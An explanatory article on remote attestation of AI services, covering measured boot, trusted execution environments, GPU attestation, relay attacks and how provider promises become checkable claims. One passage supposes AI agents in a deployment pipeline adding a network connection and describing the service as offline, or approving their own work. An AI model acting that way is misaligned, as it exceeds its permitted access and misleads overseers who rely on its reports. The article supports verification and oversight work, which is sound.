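# Remote attestation of AI deployments: proving which model, code and limits a service is running

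## What remote attestation is and what an AI deployment consists of

In remote attestation, a machine gives a distant party signed evidence of the software it has loaded. The signing key is stored in hardware that the machine's operator cannot easily open, so the distant party does not have to rely on the operator's word. Companies can use it to keep tampered laptops off their networks, and cloud customers can use it to check what a rented server has started. For an AI service, it can show which model weights, inference code and settings are running, including settings that switch off memory, tools or network access.

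Suppose a company (the provider) sells a document summariser. A customer uploads a contract or a medical file and gets back a one-page summary. The provider promises that the service keeps no memory between requests, has no tools and opens no outbound connections. Each promise is an operational bound, a stated limit on what a service can do. The customer sees only the summaries, and a service that broke all three promises could return the same text.

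Asking the provider's software to report on itself does not help much. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, explain that the computer industry put a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), into business PCs because malware can disable an antivirus program that runs with the same privileges. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, call the networked version the "Lying Endpoint" problem, in which malicious software takes over a device and also stops the device from reporting it. The summariser is a harder case because the provider, whose promise is in doubt, also controls the software, so the evidence has to come from somewhere below the software.

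### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function, H for short, turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same output, or an input that gives a chosen output, so the hash of a large file can stand for the file. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A certificate is a signed statement about who or what holds a key. In a certificate chain, each key signs the next key's certificate, so someone who trusts only a chip maker's root key can come to trust the key inside a particular chip.

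Hash functions become less secure as attacks on them improve. Finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash was supposed to take 2^80 evaluations of the function, but Osborn and Challener report that by 2013 the estimate had fallen to about 2^61.5. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend hardware that uses SHA-256, which has so far resisted such attacks. Attestation identifies programs by their hashes, so anyone who can build a harmless program and a harmful one with the same hash can pass off the harmful one as the harmless one.

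### Measured boot

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or data, which the hardware or some already measured code takes and records. Measured boot is a start-up sequence in which each stage records a hash of the next stage before running it. The hashes go into a register in protected hardware, and software cannot write a value of its own choosing there. It can only submit a measurement, and the hardware then updates the register by the rule

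`new = H(old || measurement)`

where `||` joins two strings end to end.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, illustrates layered measurement with a machine that has start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating system kernel, and notes that an application could be a further layer. Here, that application is the summariser program, so three stages follow the fixed start-up code: bootloader B, kernel K and summariser S. The register starts at a known value R0.

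```
R1 = H(R0 || H(B))    start-up code hashes the bootloader, then runs it
R2 = H(R1 || H(K))    bootloader hashes the kernel, then runs it
R3 = H(R2 || H(S))    kernel hashes the summariser, then runs it
```

Anyone with reviewed copies of B, K and S can work out R3 in advance. That expected result is a reference value.

Suppose the provider swaps in K′, a kernel that copies every uploaded document to disk. The bootloader hashes K′ before running it, so the register moves to R2′ = H(R1 || H(K′)). From then on, K′ controls the machine and can submit any measurement. To hide the swap, it would need a value x for which H(R2′ || x) equals R3, but finding one would require inverting the hash function, which is infeasible. Submitting the original kernel's hash, H(K), afterwards does not work either, because every later register value depends on R2′.

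A dishonest replacement bootloader, B′, could instead run K′ while recording H(K), but the start-up code would already have recorded H(B′). Restarting the machine clears the register, but the start-up code then runs again and records H(B′) again.

No earlier stage measures the start-up code, and Fedorkow and colleagues state that the first measurement "must be assumed to be correct". The start-up code therefore belongs to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

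Real machines load far more than three things, often in an unpredictable order, which changes the final register value even when every item is harmless. So the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. A checker applies the rule above to the log's entries and compares the result with the signed register. The log doesn't need its own signature, because if somebody has edited an entry, the two values won't match.

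Measured boot only makes a record. It does not stop K′ from running, so somebody has to read the record and decide what to do. Secure Boot is a different mechanism that verifies a signature on the bootloader before executing it.

### What a trusted execution environment isolates

On an ordinary cloud server, the operator can rewrite a program in memory after it starts, because the hypervisor (the program that runs several virtual machines on one host) has full access to each virtual machine's memory. A record of what started is therefore not enough to show what is running now.

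A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that hardware isolates from the machine's owner and operating system, and that can attest to its contents. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, with its memory encrypted. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that earlier TEEs protected single processes and lacked support for graphics processors, which is one reason for the shift to whole virtual machines. AI services tend to need the newer kind partly for the same reason. Even with a confidential virtual machine, the processors that do most of a model's arithmetic are separate devices, so the designer has to extend the protected boundary to include them.

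*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on one manufacturer's design, describes hardware built on the assumption that the hypervisor is hostile. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's private data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key the hypervisor never has. Hardware checks catch attempts to substitute memory pages, replay old contents or remap addresses. The host operator (the party that owns or runs the machine) can still schedule the virtual machine, deny it resources or turn it off, so a TEE doesn't guarantee that the service will stay up.

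It doesn't protect against the service's own bugs either. ANSSI does not consider the isolation sufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

### The attestation report and its nonce

The TEE's evidence is an attestation report, a signed document containing the measurements, a freshness value and any data the software adds. AMD's version is about a kilobyte long and contains the hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, policy flags (including one that shows whether debugging is allowed), firmware versions and 64 bytes that the software inside the virtual machine can fill with any data. A certificate chain links the signing key to AMD's root key.

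Without a freshness value, the provider could easily cheat. It could start the reviewed summariser on Monday, save the report, load a different program on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's report, whose signature is still valid, to anyone who asks. The checker prevents this by picking a random number, called a nonce, and accepting only a report that contains it. Monday's report fails this check because it was signed before the number was chosen.

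The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may have generated the measured values long before signing them, for instance at boot. A report with a nonce from this morning can contain a hash from three weeks ago, and the hash will look the same even if an attacker has broken into the running program since then. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to the scoring of grant proposals, therefore describes a passed check as evidence that the remote system *launched* with the approved software in a genuine TEE. The strength of that evidence depends on the TEE, whether the reference values are current and how far one trusts the hardware vendor.

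A more basic limit is that a hash identifies a program without describing it. If the reviewed summariser had a backdoor from the start, Asad and colleagues would expect its report to verify anyway.

### Who does what

In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues also supply the usual names for the parties. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops most internet protocols, published it as an informational document, not a formal standard.

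The *attester*, here the confidential virtual machine that runs the summariser, produces the evidence. The *verifier* checks that evidence against reference values and a policy. The *relying party*, here the customer deciding whether to upload a medical file, acts on the result. The *endorser*, typically the chip manufacturer, vouches that the hardware measures and signs properly. The *reference value provider* supplies the expected measurements.

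One organisation can fill several of these roles. A bank might run its own verifier, while a small clinic would probably rely on an auditor. The clinic can forward the machine's evidence to the auditor and wait for a verdict, or the provider can get a signed verdict beforehand and show it to every customer, like a passport.

The check loses most of its value under some combinations of roles. If the summariser's provider writes the software and is also the only source of reference values, a match proves only that the provider is running the program it chose, and the customer still doesn't know whether that program saves documents.

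### The parts of an AI deployment

The measurements should cover more than the model, because a model alone is not a service. Recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, treats models as essential components of AI systems that need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The distinction matters legally because, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes, regulations of this kind seek to give model providers and system providers different obligations. For attestation, a finer division is more useful.

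| Part | What it is | In the summariser | In an agent with the same weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | One fixed file | The same file |
| Inference engine | The program that loads the weights and computes outputs | Returns one text per request | The same engine, called again and again |
| System prompt and sampling settings | Standing instructions, and rules for choosing each next piece of text | "Summarise this document", with a length cap | Instructions to plan and finish a task |
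| Tool connections | Code that turns model output into actions | None | Web search, a command line, e-mail |
| Stored memory | Whatever the service keeps from one request to the next | None | Notes, files and past conversations |
| Network access | The connections the machine accepts or opens | Incoming requests only | Outbound connections as well |
| Logging | The records operators keep of use and faults | Error counts without document text | Full transcripts |

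The last two columns can share a set of weights because a language model's weights only determine how likely each possible continuation of a given text is. They cannot open a file or contact a website. If the summariser's model generates a well-formed request for a web search, the request simply appears in the summary as text, because the deployment has no code to carry it out. If a short program is added that looks for such requests, executes them, appends the results to the text and calls the model again, the same weights become part of an agent. The European Commission similarly describes agents as systems that typically contain at least a general-purpose model and some form of interface.

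Memory works similarly. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so when a service uses details from last week's conversation, other software has stored them and added them to the model's input. That software may not be called "memory". Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists document retrieval, prompt caching and MCP, a protocol that connects models to outside tools and data, among the features that bring in data from storage, caches or external sources. A debugging log that contains the customer's file would also break the no-memory promise, even if the model never reads it.

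So a hash of the weights, even a reliable one, can't verify any of the summariser's three promises. Recent proposals record more than the weights, to different degrees. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a signed record for each answer. The record would contain hashes of the query, the response and the model's weight manifest, along with the engine version, the device and the quantization level (how coarsely the engine rounds the weights). These fields describe the computation well, but none of them would reveal a tool connection or an open network port.

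*KNOX* (2026) comes closer to covering the whole deployment. It attests to a plan of permitted tool use, including the system calls those tools declare, and ties each output to the weights and the input, including the prompt and context. It also records whether each proposed action passed the applicable guards before the tool ran. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), the provider commits to the weights and serving configuration together when the service starts, so any change to the configuration produces a different attestation report. This works only for configuration that is measured. With the AMD design, the launch measurement typically leaves out whatever the machine loads after boot, such as files from a disk or code from the network, and a provider could keep a tool list in either place.

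### Keeping data secret and proving what runs

Most interest in TEEs for AI has been about secrecy. A hospital may want to use a model without exposing patient files to the cloud company, or a developer may want to run its model on someone else's servers without revealing the weights. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) distinguishes this secrecy work from research that uses TEEs for integrity, for example to prove that a model achieved a stated performance or fairness score, with far less computation than purely mathematical proofs need. The summariser's promises are about integrity, because the customer wants to know what program is handling the file.

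The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE as an environment that prevents outsiders from viewing data in use and from altering the data or the code. It separately lists attestability, the ability to show any of this to someone else, as an optional feature. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly require confidentiality for user data but make it optional to let the data's owner verify and audit the program. Without that addition, they write, the processing may still be confidential, but the owner has to trust the company behind the model.

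A summariser could easily satisfy the first goal and still fail the customer. Even with encrypted memory and a TEE that keeps the cloud company out, its own code could save a copy of every document for the provider without any breach. Conversely, secrecy hardly matters if the documents are published court rulings, but a court that relies on the summaries may still want proof of which model and instructions produced them.

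The two goals overlap because the proof depends on keeping the attestation key secret. An attacker who extracts that key can sign a report for any software. Learning the contents of one document by timing the processor breaks that document's secrecy but leaves the proof intact.

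## Who needs the proof and what it should claim

Before building an attested service, the designer has to know who will rely on the proof and whom that person distrusts. A customer who trusts the summariser's provider but not the cloud company needs much less evidence than one who trusts neither.

### Relying parties and whom they distrust

Suppose a clinic wants to upload medical files to a provider that rents its machines from a cloud company. If the clinic trusts the provider and only fears that the cloud company's staff could read the files, the provider can check the attestation reports on the clinic's behalf. The provider wrote the software, so it already has the reference values and doesn't have to publish anything.

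If the provider may cheat too, the clinic needs reference values from somebody else. A person the clinic trusts has to read the source code, build the program from it and get the same measurement the machine reports. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes what has to be public for this: the source code, hashes of the program built from it, and logs of what ran and when. The weights can stay secret, since a published hash is enough to identify them. If the provider and the cloud company cooperate, or are one firm, the hardware has to resist an opponent who wrote the software and can open the machine's case.

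A customer may want proof even from a provider it considers honest, because courts can compel the provider to hand over stored data and thieves can steal it. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* cites a lawsuit between the New York Times and OpenAI in which OpenAI was compelled to produce 20 million user chats.

An auditor can often read the source code under a confidentiality agreement, so the provider doesn't have to make it public. The auditor's main worry is that the provider will show one program and run another. If the auditor publishes the measurement of the program it reviewed, customers can compare it with the one in the machine's report. The host operator is also a concern if it could swap the software without the provider's knowledge.

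The clinic needs a fresh report before it uploads anything, but some audits happen long after the event. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* considers a public agency that scores proposals with a rubric it keeps secret so that applicants can't write to it. A rejected applicant may suspect that the agency used the wrong model or rubric, or fed the model an altered copy of the proposal. The paper suggests a signed, timestamped record for each proposal that links hashes of the submission to the output and to the measured model and rubric. An appeals board can check that record months later without showing the applicant the rubric.

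A regulator can legally demand the code, so little has to be public, but it may face a well-funded provider and host operator working together. It also needs proof about every machine in the service, whereas the clinic only needs proof about the machine that handles its own files. A provider could show inspectors ten compliant machines and serve most customers from a hundred others, and all ten reports would verify. The regulator therefore also needs a complete inventory, or a way to make customers' software refuse machines that have not passed the check. States checking each other's compliance with an international agreement would face the same problem with a stronger opponent.

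The last case is an overseer of an automated pipeline. A company's AI agents might write and deploy 200 small services a day, while its staff can review only five. The overseer may well trust the host operator, which could be their own employer. Cheating is likely to come from the provider's side. For example, an agent might add a network connection to get a task done and describe the service as offline. Nothing has to be public, but the reviewed code and the reference values must be stored where the pipeline can't change them, or the pipeline could approve its own work.

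Speed is also a problem, because each new service has a new measurement, and staff who approved each one by hand would again have to review 200 programs. They could instead review one outer layer that blocks any program inside it from using tools or the network, and require that layer's measurement in every deployment. The overseer would then know some things each service cannot do, but not much about what it does.

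### What providers offer now

Customers have recently had reason to ask for proof. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the company changed its retention policy.

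Kerner mainly discusses a product that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, launched on 16 September 2026. Model Vault gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. Its new encrypted tier runs that deployment in a confidential virtual machine on Intel or AMD processors, with Nvidia graphics processors in their own confidential mode, and costs the same as the standard version. Cohere says that neither its own staff nor the cloud provider can read customer data, and that every inference returns an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens once, when the machine boots, or on every request.

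Until Cohere releases its full serving stack as open source, its product gives better evidence against a dishonest cloud company than against a dishonest Cohere. Intel's Trust Authority, a verification service, holds the reference values for Cohere's approved hardware and software and confirms at boot that each machine matches them. This shows that the machine started the registered program, but somebody outside Cohere has to read the program to find out whether it logs prompts. The planned release would let auditors do this, but it had not happened at launch.

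OpenAI is at an earlier stage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X on 25 November 2026 that the company was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the system handles prompts and responses inside isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify. OpenAI lists it as an alpha product and has given no date for general release. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can support safeguards against misuse as well as privacy. As with Cohere, the value of Private Inference to a customer who distrusts OpenAI will depend largely on who can read the code behind the measurement.

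Anthropic published a design for confidential inference in 2025. Its newer scheme for business customers, announced in September, instead keeps data in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's own keys, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a Chinese news report. This gives the customer control over the stored copies, but doesn't by itself identify the program that reads the prompt.

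Smaller companies such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already use TEEs as a selling point. Phala offers attestation as evidence that it follows its zero-retention policy, although Miller also describes attacks on Phala and NEAR AI. Apple, Google and Meta run private AI clouds. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, describes Google's version as difficult to verify because Google has released neither the source code nor a binary for inspection. Without either, an outsider cannot work out a reference value.

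The big cloud companies also sell the components separately. Google rents out confidential virtual machines and runs an attestation service, and Amazon offers Nitro Enclaves, which isolate work on ordinary processors. A company can use these to protect a model it runs itself. But *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which used vendor documentation saved in May 2026, found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered TEE-protected inference through the interface customers use to call a model. So customers can get an attestation report when they rent the machine, but not when they send a prompt to Gemini on Vertex AI.

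### How ready attestation is, and whether any law requires it

Ansari's paper, published in September 2026, rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI while it is in use as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. It rates attestation of inference inside a TEE as near-term, meaning the technology exists but needs roughly two to three years of integration or scaling. Ansari chose this rating because the chips and cloud infrastructure are already in production, but none of the four vendors in the sample (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) had connected them to its model interface, so the obstacle appears to be what vendors choose to sell.

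Ansari rates a more demanding mechanism lower, placing it in the research category, roughly five to ten years away. This mechanism would attach to each output a certificate that binds it to its input, the weights and the TEE's configuration. A report that arrives alongside an answer would not meet this definition, because the report could be genuine while the answer came from another machine.

The "near-term" rating probably understates what a buyer can get in December 2026. The vendor evidence predates Cohere's launch and OpenAI's test, and Cohere was not in the sample. Ansari also excluded Azure OpenAI as largely OpenAI's product with Microsoft's controls around it. The paper on grant evaluation describes a separate Azure service that runs a language model inside an Intel confidential virtual machine and publishes an attestation policy naming the approved versions of the model, runtime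 and system prompt.

But a mechanism that is available may still be weak. Ansari assesses twenty mechanisms against four kinds of adversary (the model's developer, the company that deploys it, the end user, and someone who fine-tunes it or builds on it), each at three levels of capability. Of these twelve combinations, TEE attestation is adequate in two, partly effective in six and inadequate in one, and the other three don't apply. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, which may matter to a regulator even if a clinic never faces such a deployer.

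No law in force appears to require attestation of an AI service. Ansari compares the European Union's training-compute threshold for models with systemic risk, a revoked US executive order and the United Kingdom's non-statutory code. All three use training computation as their trigger and leave out inference.

California's Senate Bill 53 comes somewhat closer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law leaves frontier AI companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. An agency with such powers could accept an attestation report as evidence of which model a company had deployed, but that does not oblige companies to produce one.

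### Turning a promise into checkable claims

Providers usually write their promises for customers and lawyers, and nobody can check a program against a promise until someone makes the promise more exact. OpenAI's Zero Data Retention policy is clearer than most. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. A footnote adds that OpenAI does keep images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and legally required reports. OpenAI's automated safety systems can also send the company a limited signal about the type of misuse they detect, without the underlying text.

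So a reviewer who looked for a program that stores and transmits nothing would reject OpenAI's service even if OpenAI kept its promise. To be checkable, the promise would have to specify the data it covers, the deadline for deleting that data, the images the service may keep, and the exact contents of the safety signal. A free-text field in that signal, for example, could hold a whole prompt. One test of a claim's wording is whether two reviewers reading the same program would agree on whether it breaks the claim.

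It also helps to sort claims by what would make them true:

- A *byte claim* is that the machine has loaded these exact bytes, for example the weights file with a given hash.
- An *enforcement claim* is that the machine has loaded code that enforces a stated limit, for example code that blocks every outbound connection.
- A *behaviour claim* is that the service behaves in a certain way, for example that its summaries never leave out a payment deadline.

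Attestation provides direct evidence for byte claims and enforcement claims. For a byte claim, the checker compares the reported measurement with the reference value. An enforcement claim also needs a reviewer to read the code and confirm that it enforces the limit. Behaviour claims depend on what the model does with inputs that nobody has tried yet, which a hash can't show. The grant paper makes the same distinction. Its records can show that the declared model and rubric processed an unaltered proposal, but not that the score was fair. Testing can provide some evidence about behaviour, and attestation can at most tie the test results to a particular model.

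Many promises that sound like behaviour claims work better as enforcement claims. If a service promises that it "doesn't remember you", a reviewer would do better to check that the program has nowhere to save a document and clears its working memory after each request than to test what the model recalls. A service that saves every contract to a disk the model never reads could still pass a test in which the reviewer uploads a contract on Monday and asks about it on Tuesday.

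Some promises have to be replaced with stronger ones that can be proved. Nothing measured today can verify "We will never train on your documents," because that depends on what people do with copies later, possibly on other machines. The customer can instead ask for proof that no copy survives the request or leaves the machine, so the provider would have nothing to train on.

### The summariser's four claims

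The summariser uses a model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights). At two bytes each, a common precision, the weights take up 140 GB. The provider could save money by rounding each parameter to fit in half a byte, which would shrink the file to 35 GB and might change some of the summaries. It could still truthfully advertise a 70-billion-parameter model, so the proof has to identify the file itself.

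| Loose promise | Checkable claim | A breach that the loose wording might hide |
|---|---|---|
| "We use this model" | The service computes every summary with the 140 GB of weights that match the published root hash | Switching to the 35 GB version at busy times |
| "We keep no memory" | After the service has sent a summary, nothing derived from the document or the summary remains in storage, in logs or anywhere a later request can reach | A crash report that contains part of a medical file |
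| "It only summarises" | The service returns the model's output to the requester as text and does nothing else with it | Code that looks up court cases named in the model's output |
| "Your files stay here" | The machine answers connections that customers open and never opens one itself | An error-reporting library that contacts another company |

The short root hash in the first row commits to all 140 GB. That row combines a byte claim with an enforcement claim, because a machine could load the named weights and still answer with a different model. The checker therefore has to know that the right file is present and that the inference engine uses no other. The remaining rows are enforcement claims.

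The claims also depend on one another, so a customer who mainly cares about memory has to check the network claim too. If the service could open outbound connections, it could keep nothing on its own disk and still send every document to another company's server. Even with those connections blocked, the program could write the documents to a disk that the host operator can read.

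## Choosing the hardware and measuring the boot chain

To support the summariser's claims, builders need hardware that measures the service's software and signs the result. Most choose Amazon's, AMD's or Intel's method of isolating work on the CPU. If the service uses GPUs, they add NVIDIA's confidential computing mode.

| Platform | What goes into the measurement | Who signs | Whom the customer has to trust |
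|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The enclave's image, with its operating system and program | Amazon's hypervisor | Amazon, which also runs the machines |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The virtual machine's initial memory, in one hash | A security processor on AMD's chip | AMD |
| Intel TDX | The virtual firmware in one register, later stages in four more | An Intel program on the host | Intel |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | The GPU's firmware and configuration | The GPU | NVIDIA, and the maker of the CPU's TEE |

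In every row, the customer also has to trust the measured software and assume that nobody attacks the machine physically.

### Whose signature the customer relies on

A Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine that a company splits off from a server it rents from Amazon. The builder packages the program and its libraries as an image, and Amazon's hypervisor supplies a signed document containing the image's hashes. In the design Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, an enclave can reach the outside only through a tunnel to its host. This suits a summariser that must not open connections, although too broad a list of permitted destinations would remove the benefit.

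The drawback is that Amazon both signs the evidence and runs the machine. A clinic that distrusts only the summariser's provider may not mind, but one that distrusts Amazon would be relying on Amazon's signature. Amazon says its design gives its operators no access, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed that claim in 2023. A model with 70 billion parameters would also run very slowly on an enclave's ordinary processors.

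With AMD and Intel hardware, the company that signs is usually separate from the host operator. AMD's chip computes its signing key from secrets fused into the silicon and from its firmware versions, so a verifier can reject chips whose firmware has known flaws. Asad and colleagues describe an alternative key that cloud companies can use to avoid revealing which chip produced a report. This would be a problem for a regulator who needs a complete inventory, because ten such reports could come from ten machines or from one.

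*Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains that on Intel's platform, the TDX module produces the evidence and a separate program, the Quoting Enclave, signs it. The module is Intel software that runs in a processor mode the hypervisor cannot enter. Intel also issues the certificates that tie the signing key to a particular platform.

### One boot on Intel TDX

Five registers in Intel's attestation report (Intel calls it a quote) describe the virtual machine's software. The TDX module fills the first, MRTD, before the machine starts. Software inside the machine then extends the other four, RTMR0 to RTMR3, using the same hash-chain rule as in the measured boot example. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists what each one holds in its product. For the summariser, a boot would go roughly like this:

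1. The hypervisor hands the TDX module the virtual firmware, page by page. The module hashes the pages and their addresses into MRTD and closes that register before the virtual machine runs its first instruction.
2. The firmware starts, reads the configuration that the host supplies, such as the memory layout, and hashes it into RTMR0.
3. The firmware hashes the kernel into RTMR1 and runs it.
4. The boot software hashes the kernel's command line and the initial ramdisk into RTMR2. The ramdisk is a small file system that the kernel unpacks into memory and uses first. The division between RTMR1 and RTMR2 varies somewhat with the boot loader.
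5. The builder's own start-up code hashes the summariser program and its settings into RTMR3, then runs the program. An ordinary boot leaves RTMR3 empty, so the builder has to add this step.

A verifier who has the reviewed files can do the same arithmetic on any computer. Leaving out the minor entries that real firmware adds, and writing 0 for a register's starting value of 48 zero bytes, the expected values are:

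```
MRTD  = hash over the firmware's pages and addresses, in loading order
RTMR0 = H(0 || H(host-supplied configuration))
RTMR1 = H(0 || H(kernel))
RTMR2 = H(H(0 || H(command line)) || H(ramdisk))
RTMR3 = H(0 || H(summariser program and settings))
```

MRTD is the easiest to predict because it depends only on the firmware file and how the host loads it. RTMR0 is harder to predict because it depends on the configuration the host chooses, and giving the machine more memory or processors can change the value. The verifier can keep one reference value for each machine size, or replay the log and judge its entries one at a time.

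The five registers do not cover the TDX module itself. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes separate fields for the module's measurement and for the security version of the trusted computing base. A verifier that ignores these fields could accept a report from a module with a known flaw.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra et al., 2026) shows how a builder can use these values to stop a bad boot as well as record it. Manifold Labs, the company behind the paper, rents out machines that belong to anonymous hardware owners. It encrypts each virtual machine's disk, computes the expected boot measurement in advance and stores that value with the disk's key. At start-up, a small program in the ramdisk sends a report to the key service. The service releases the key only if the measurements match, so an owner who modifies the kernel cannot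 decrypt the disk.

Correct register values do not keep administrators out if the measured software lets them in. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a program many companies use to manage their servers, can enter a confidential virtual machine with a standard command and act there with full privileges. In the paper's design, a measured kernel module attests to the AI program, and a separate service gives decryption keys only to that program. Cohere instead enforces a policy that allows only approved containers and processes to run. A reviewer of the summariser would have to check for such access before believing any claim about memory.

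### The single launch measurement of SEV-SNP

AMD's security processor produces one launch measurement. For each page of initial memory, it updates a running hash:

`new = SHA-384(old, page hash, address, page type, permissions)`

If the host supplies the kernel directly at launch, the final value covers the firmware, kernel, ramdisk, command line and initial processor state. A public tool, sev-snp-measure, computes the expected value from those files and the number of virtual processors.

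The verifier then compares one value instead of the five in Intel's report, but a mismatch doesn't show which part changed. The hardware also has no register for programs that start later. A builder can put the summariser program in the ramdisk, where the launch measurement covers it, or add another way to record what loads after boot.

Cohere's AMD deployments on Microsoft's Azure cloud use a virtual TPM for this. Their launch measurement covers only Microsoft's paravisor, a layer of firmware that runs the virtual TPM. The virtual TPM's registers record the boot chain, kernel, ramdisk and command line, and the hardware report's user-data field ties them to AMD's signature. The customer therefore has to trust Microsoft's paravisor as well as AMD's chip. A verifier that checked only the launch measurement would accept any operating system running on top of the paravisor.

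AMD also lets the builder block a wrong launch by signing the expected measurement beforehand. The security processor stops the launch if the actual measurement differs. Later reports include a hash of the builder's signing key, so a verifier can approve a key instead of a long list of measurements. This could help the overseer whose pipeline deploys 200 services a day, as long as the pipeline's agents cannot use the key.

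### Why the GPU needs its own report

The host can copy every document even when the CPU's report is entirely correct. The CPU protects the virtual machine's private memory, but the text and the weights also have to cross the PCIe link to reach the GPU. Without further protection, the host can read and alter that traffic. It could also attach a GPU with modified firmware that returns different results, and the CPU's measurements would not change.

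NVIDIA's mode closes most of this gap. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how it works from driver code, patents and experiments on an H100, because NVIDIA has published few of the details. The GPU stops the host from reading its protected memory. The GPU and the driver inside the confidential virtual machine encrypt or sign the data they exchange, then pass it through a buffer that the host can see.

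The GPU's report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions. The GPU signs the report with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware, and a chain of five certificates links that key to NVIDIA's root. The verifier checks the chain, queries an NVIDIA service to see whether any certificate has been revoked, and downloads signed reference values for the reported versions.

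NVIDIA supplies both the hardware and the reference values used to check it. Because most of the firmware is closed, outsiders cannot check what code many of the hashes represent. The GPU's attestation report also doesn't identify the language model. Evidence about the model has to come from the CPU side, where measured software controls what is sent to the GPU.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that its design does not protect against, including a malicious virtual machine image from the model provider and an application that logs users' data.

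### Joining the two reports

Suppose a dishonest host connects the summariser to a GPU with altered firmware and forwards every attestation request to a genuine GPU in another machine. The genuine GPU would sign the right nonce. A verifier that received the CPU and GPU reports as separate documents would have no reason to reject either.

In Patidar and colleagues' design, the virtual machine collects the GPU's report and commits to it, together with the verifier's nonce, in the user-data field of the Intel CPU's report. The field holds only 64 bytes, so in practice a builder would put a hash there. Nobody can later pair that CPU report with a different GPU report, but the host could still have forwarded the request before the virtual machine built its own report.

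To prevent that, the builder has to tie the GPU's report to the encrypted connection. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, the driver and the GPU negotiate a shared secret and derive from it the keys that protect their traffic. A full joint check could then run as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to the confidential virtual machine.
2. The measured driver sets up an encrypted session with the GPU and requests a report containing the nonce.
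3. Measured code checks the GPU's report and confirms that the GPU that signed it is the one at the other end of the session.
4. The virtual machine puts a hash of the nonce and the GPU's report into its own report, which the CPU's signing key then covers.
5. The verifier checks the CPU's report, recomputes the hash and checks the GPU's report.

If the host tries to forward requests now, the altered GPU cannot read the documents because it lacks the session keys. The host could forward the entire session to the genuine GPU, but then that GPU would do the work.

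The third step is easy to leave out, and the industry has not fully standardised it. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, said in a June talk that one of the challenges they had met was binding separate components together to protect against relay and substitution attacks. Gu and colleagues also found a weakness in the connection between the driver and the GPU. The commands are encrypted, but much of the surrounding metadata is not, and a hostile host may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

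### Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 paper describes a complete service built on such hardware. It presents a reference design but no performance figures. The design has three components: the inference service, a procedure for preparing the model, and an environment for building the software.

In the inference service, the host runs a loader and communication programs outside the TEE. The program inside the TEE decrypts the weights and the user's input, runs the model and returns the output. Its code contains no secrets, so the model's owner, the cloud company and the customers can all read it.

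The model's owner encrypts the weights and can then keep them in ordinary cloud storage, while a key service holds the decryption key. The program in the TEE sends the key service an attestation report containing a one-time public key. The service checks the report, then encrypts the decryption key so that only this copy of the program can use it. A customer can protect a document in much the same way.

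A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but someone who took over the model owner's administrator account could edit the access rules and decrypt the weights. Running the key service inside the TEE avoids this but is harder to do, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage.

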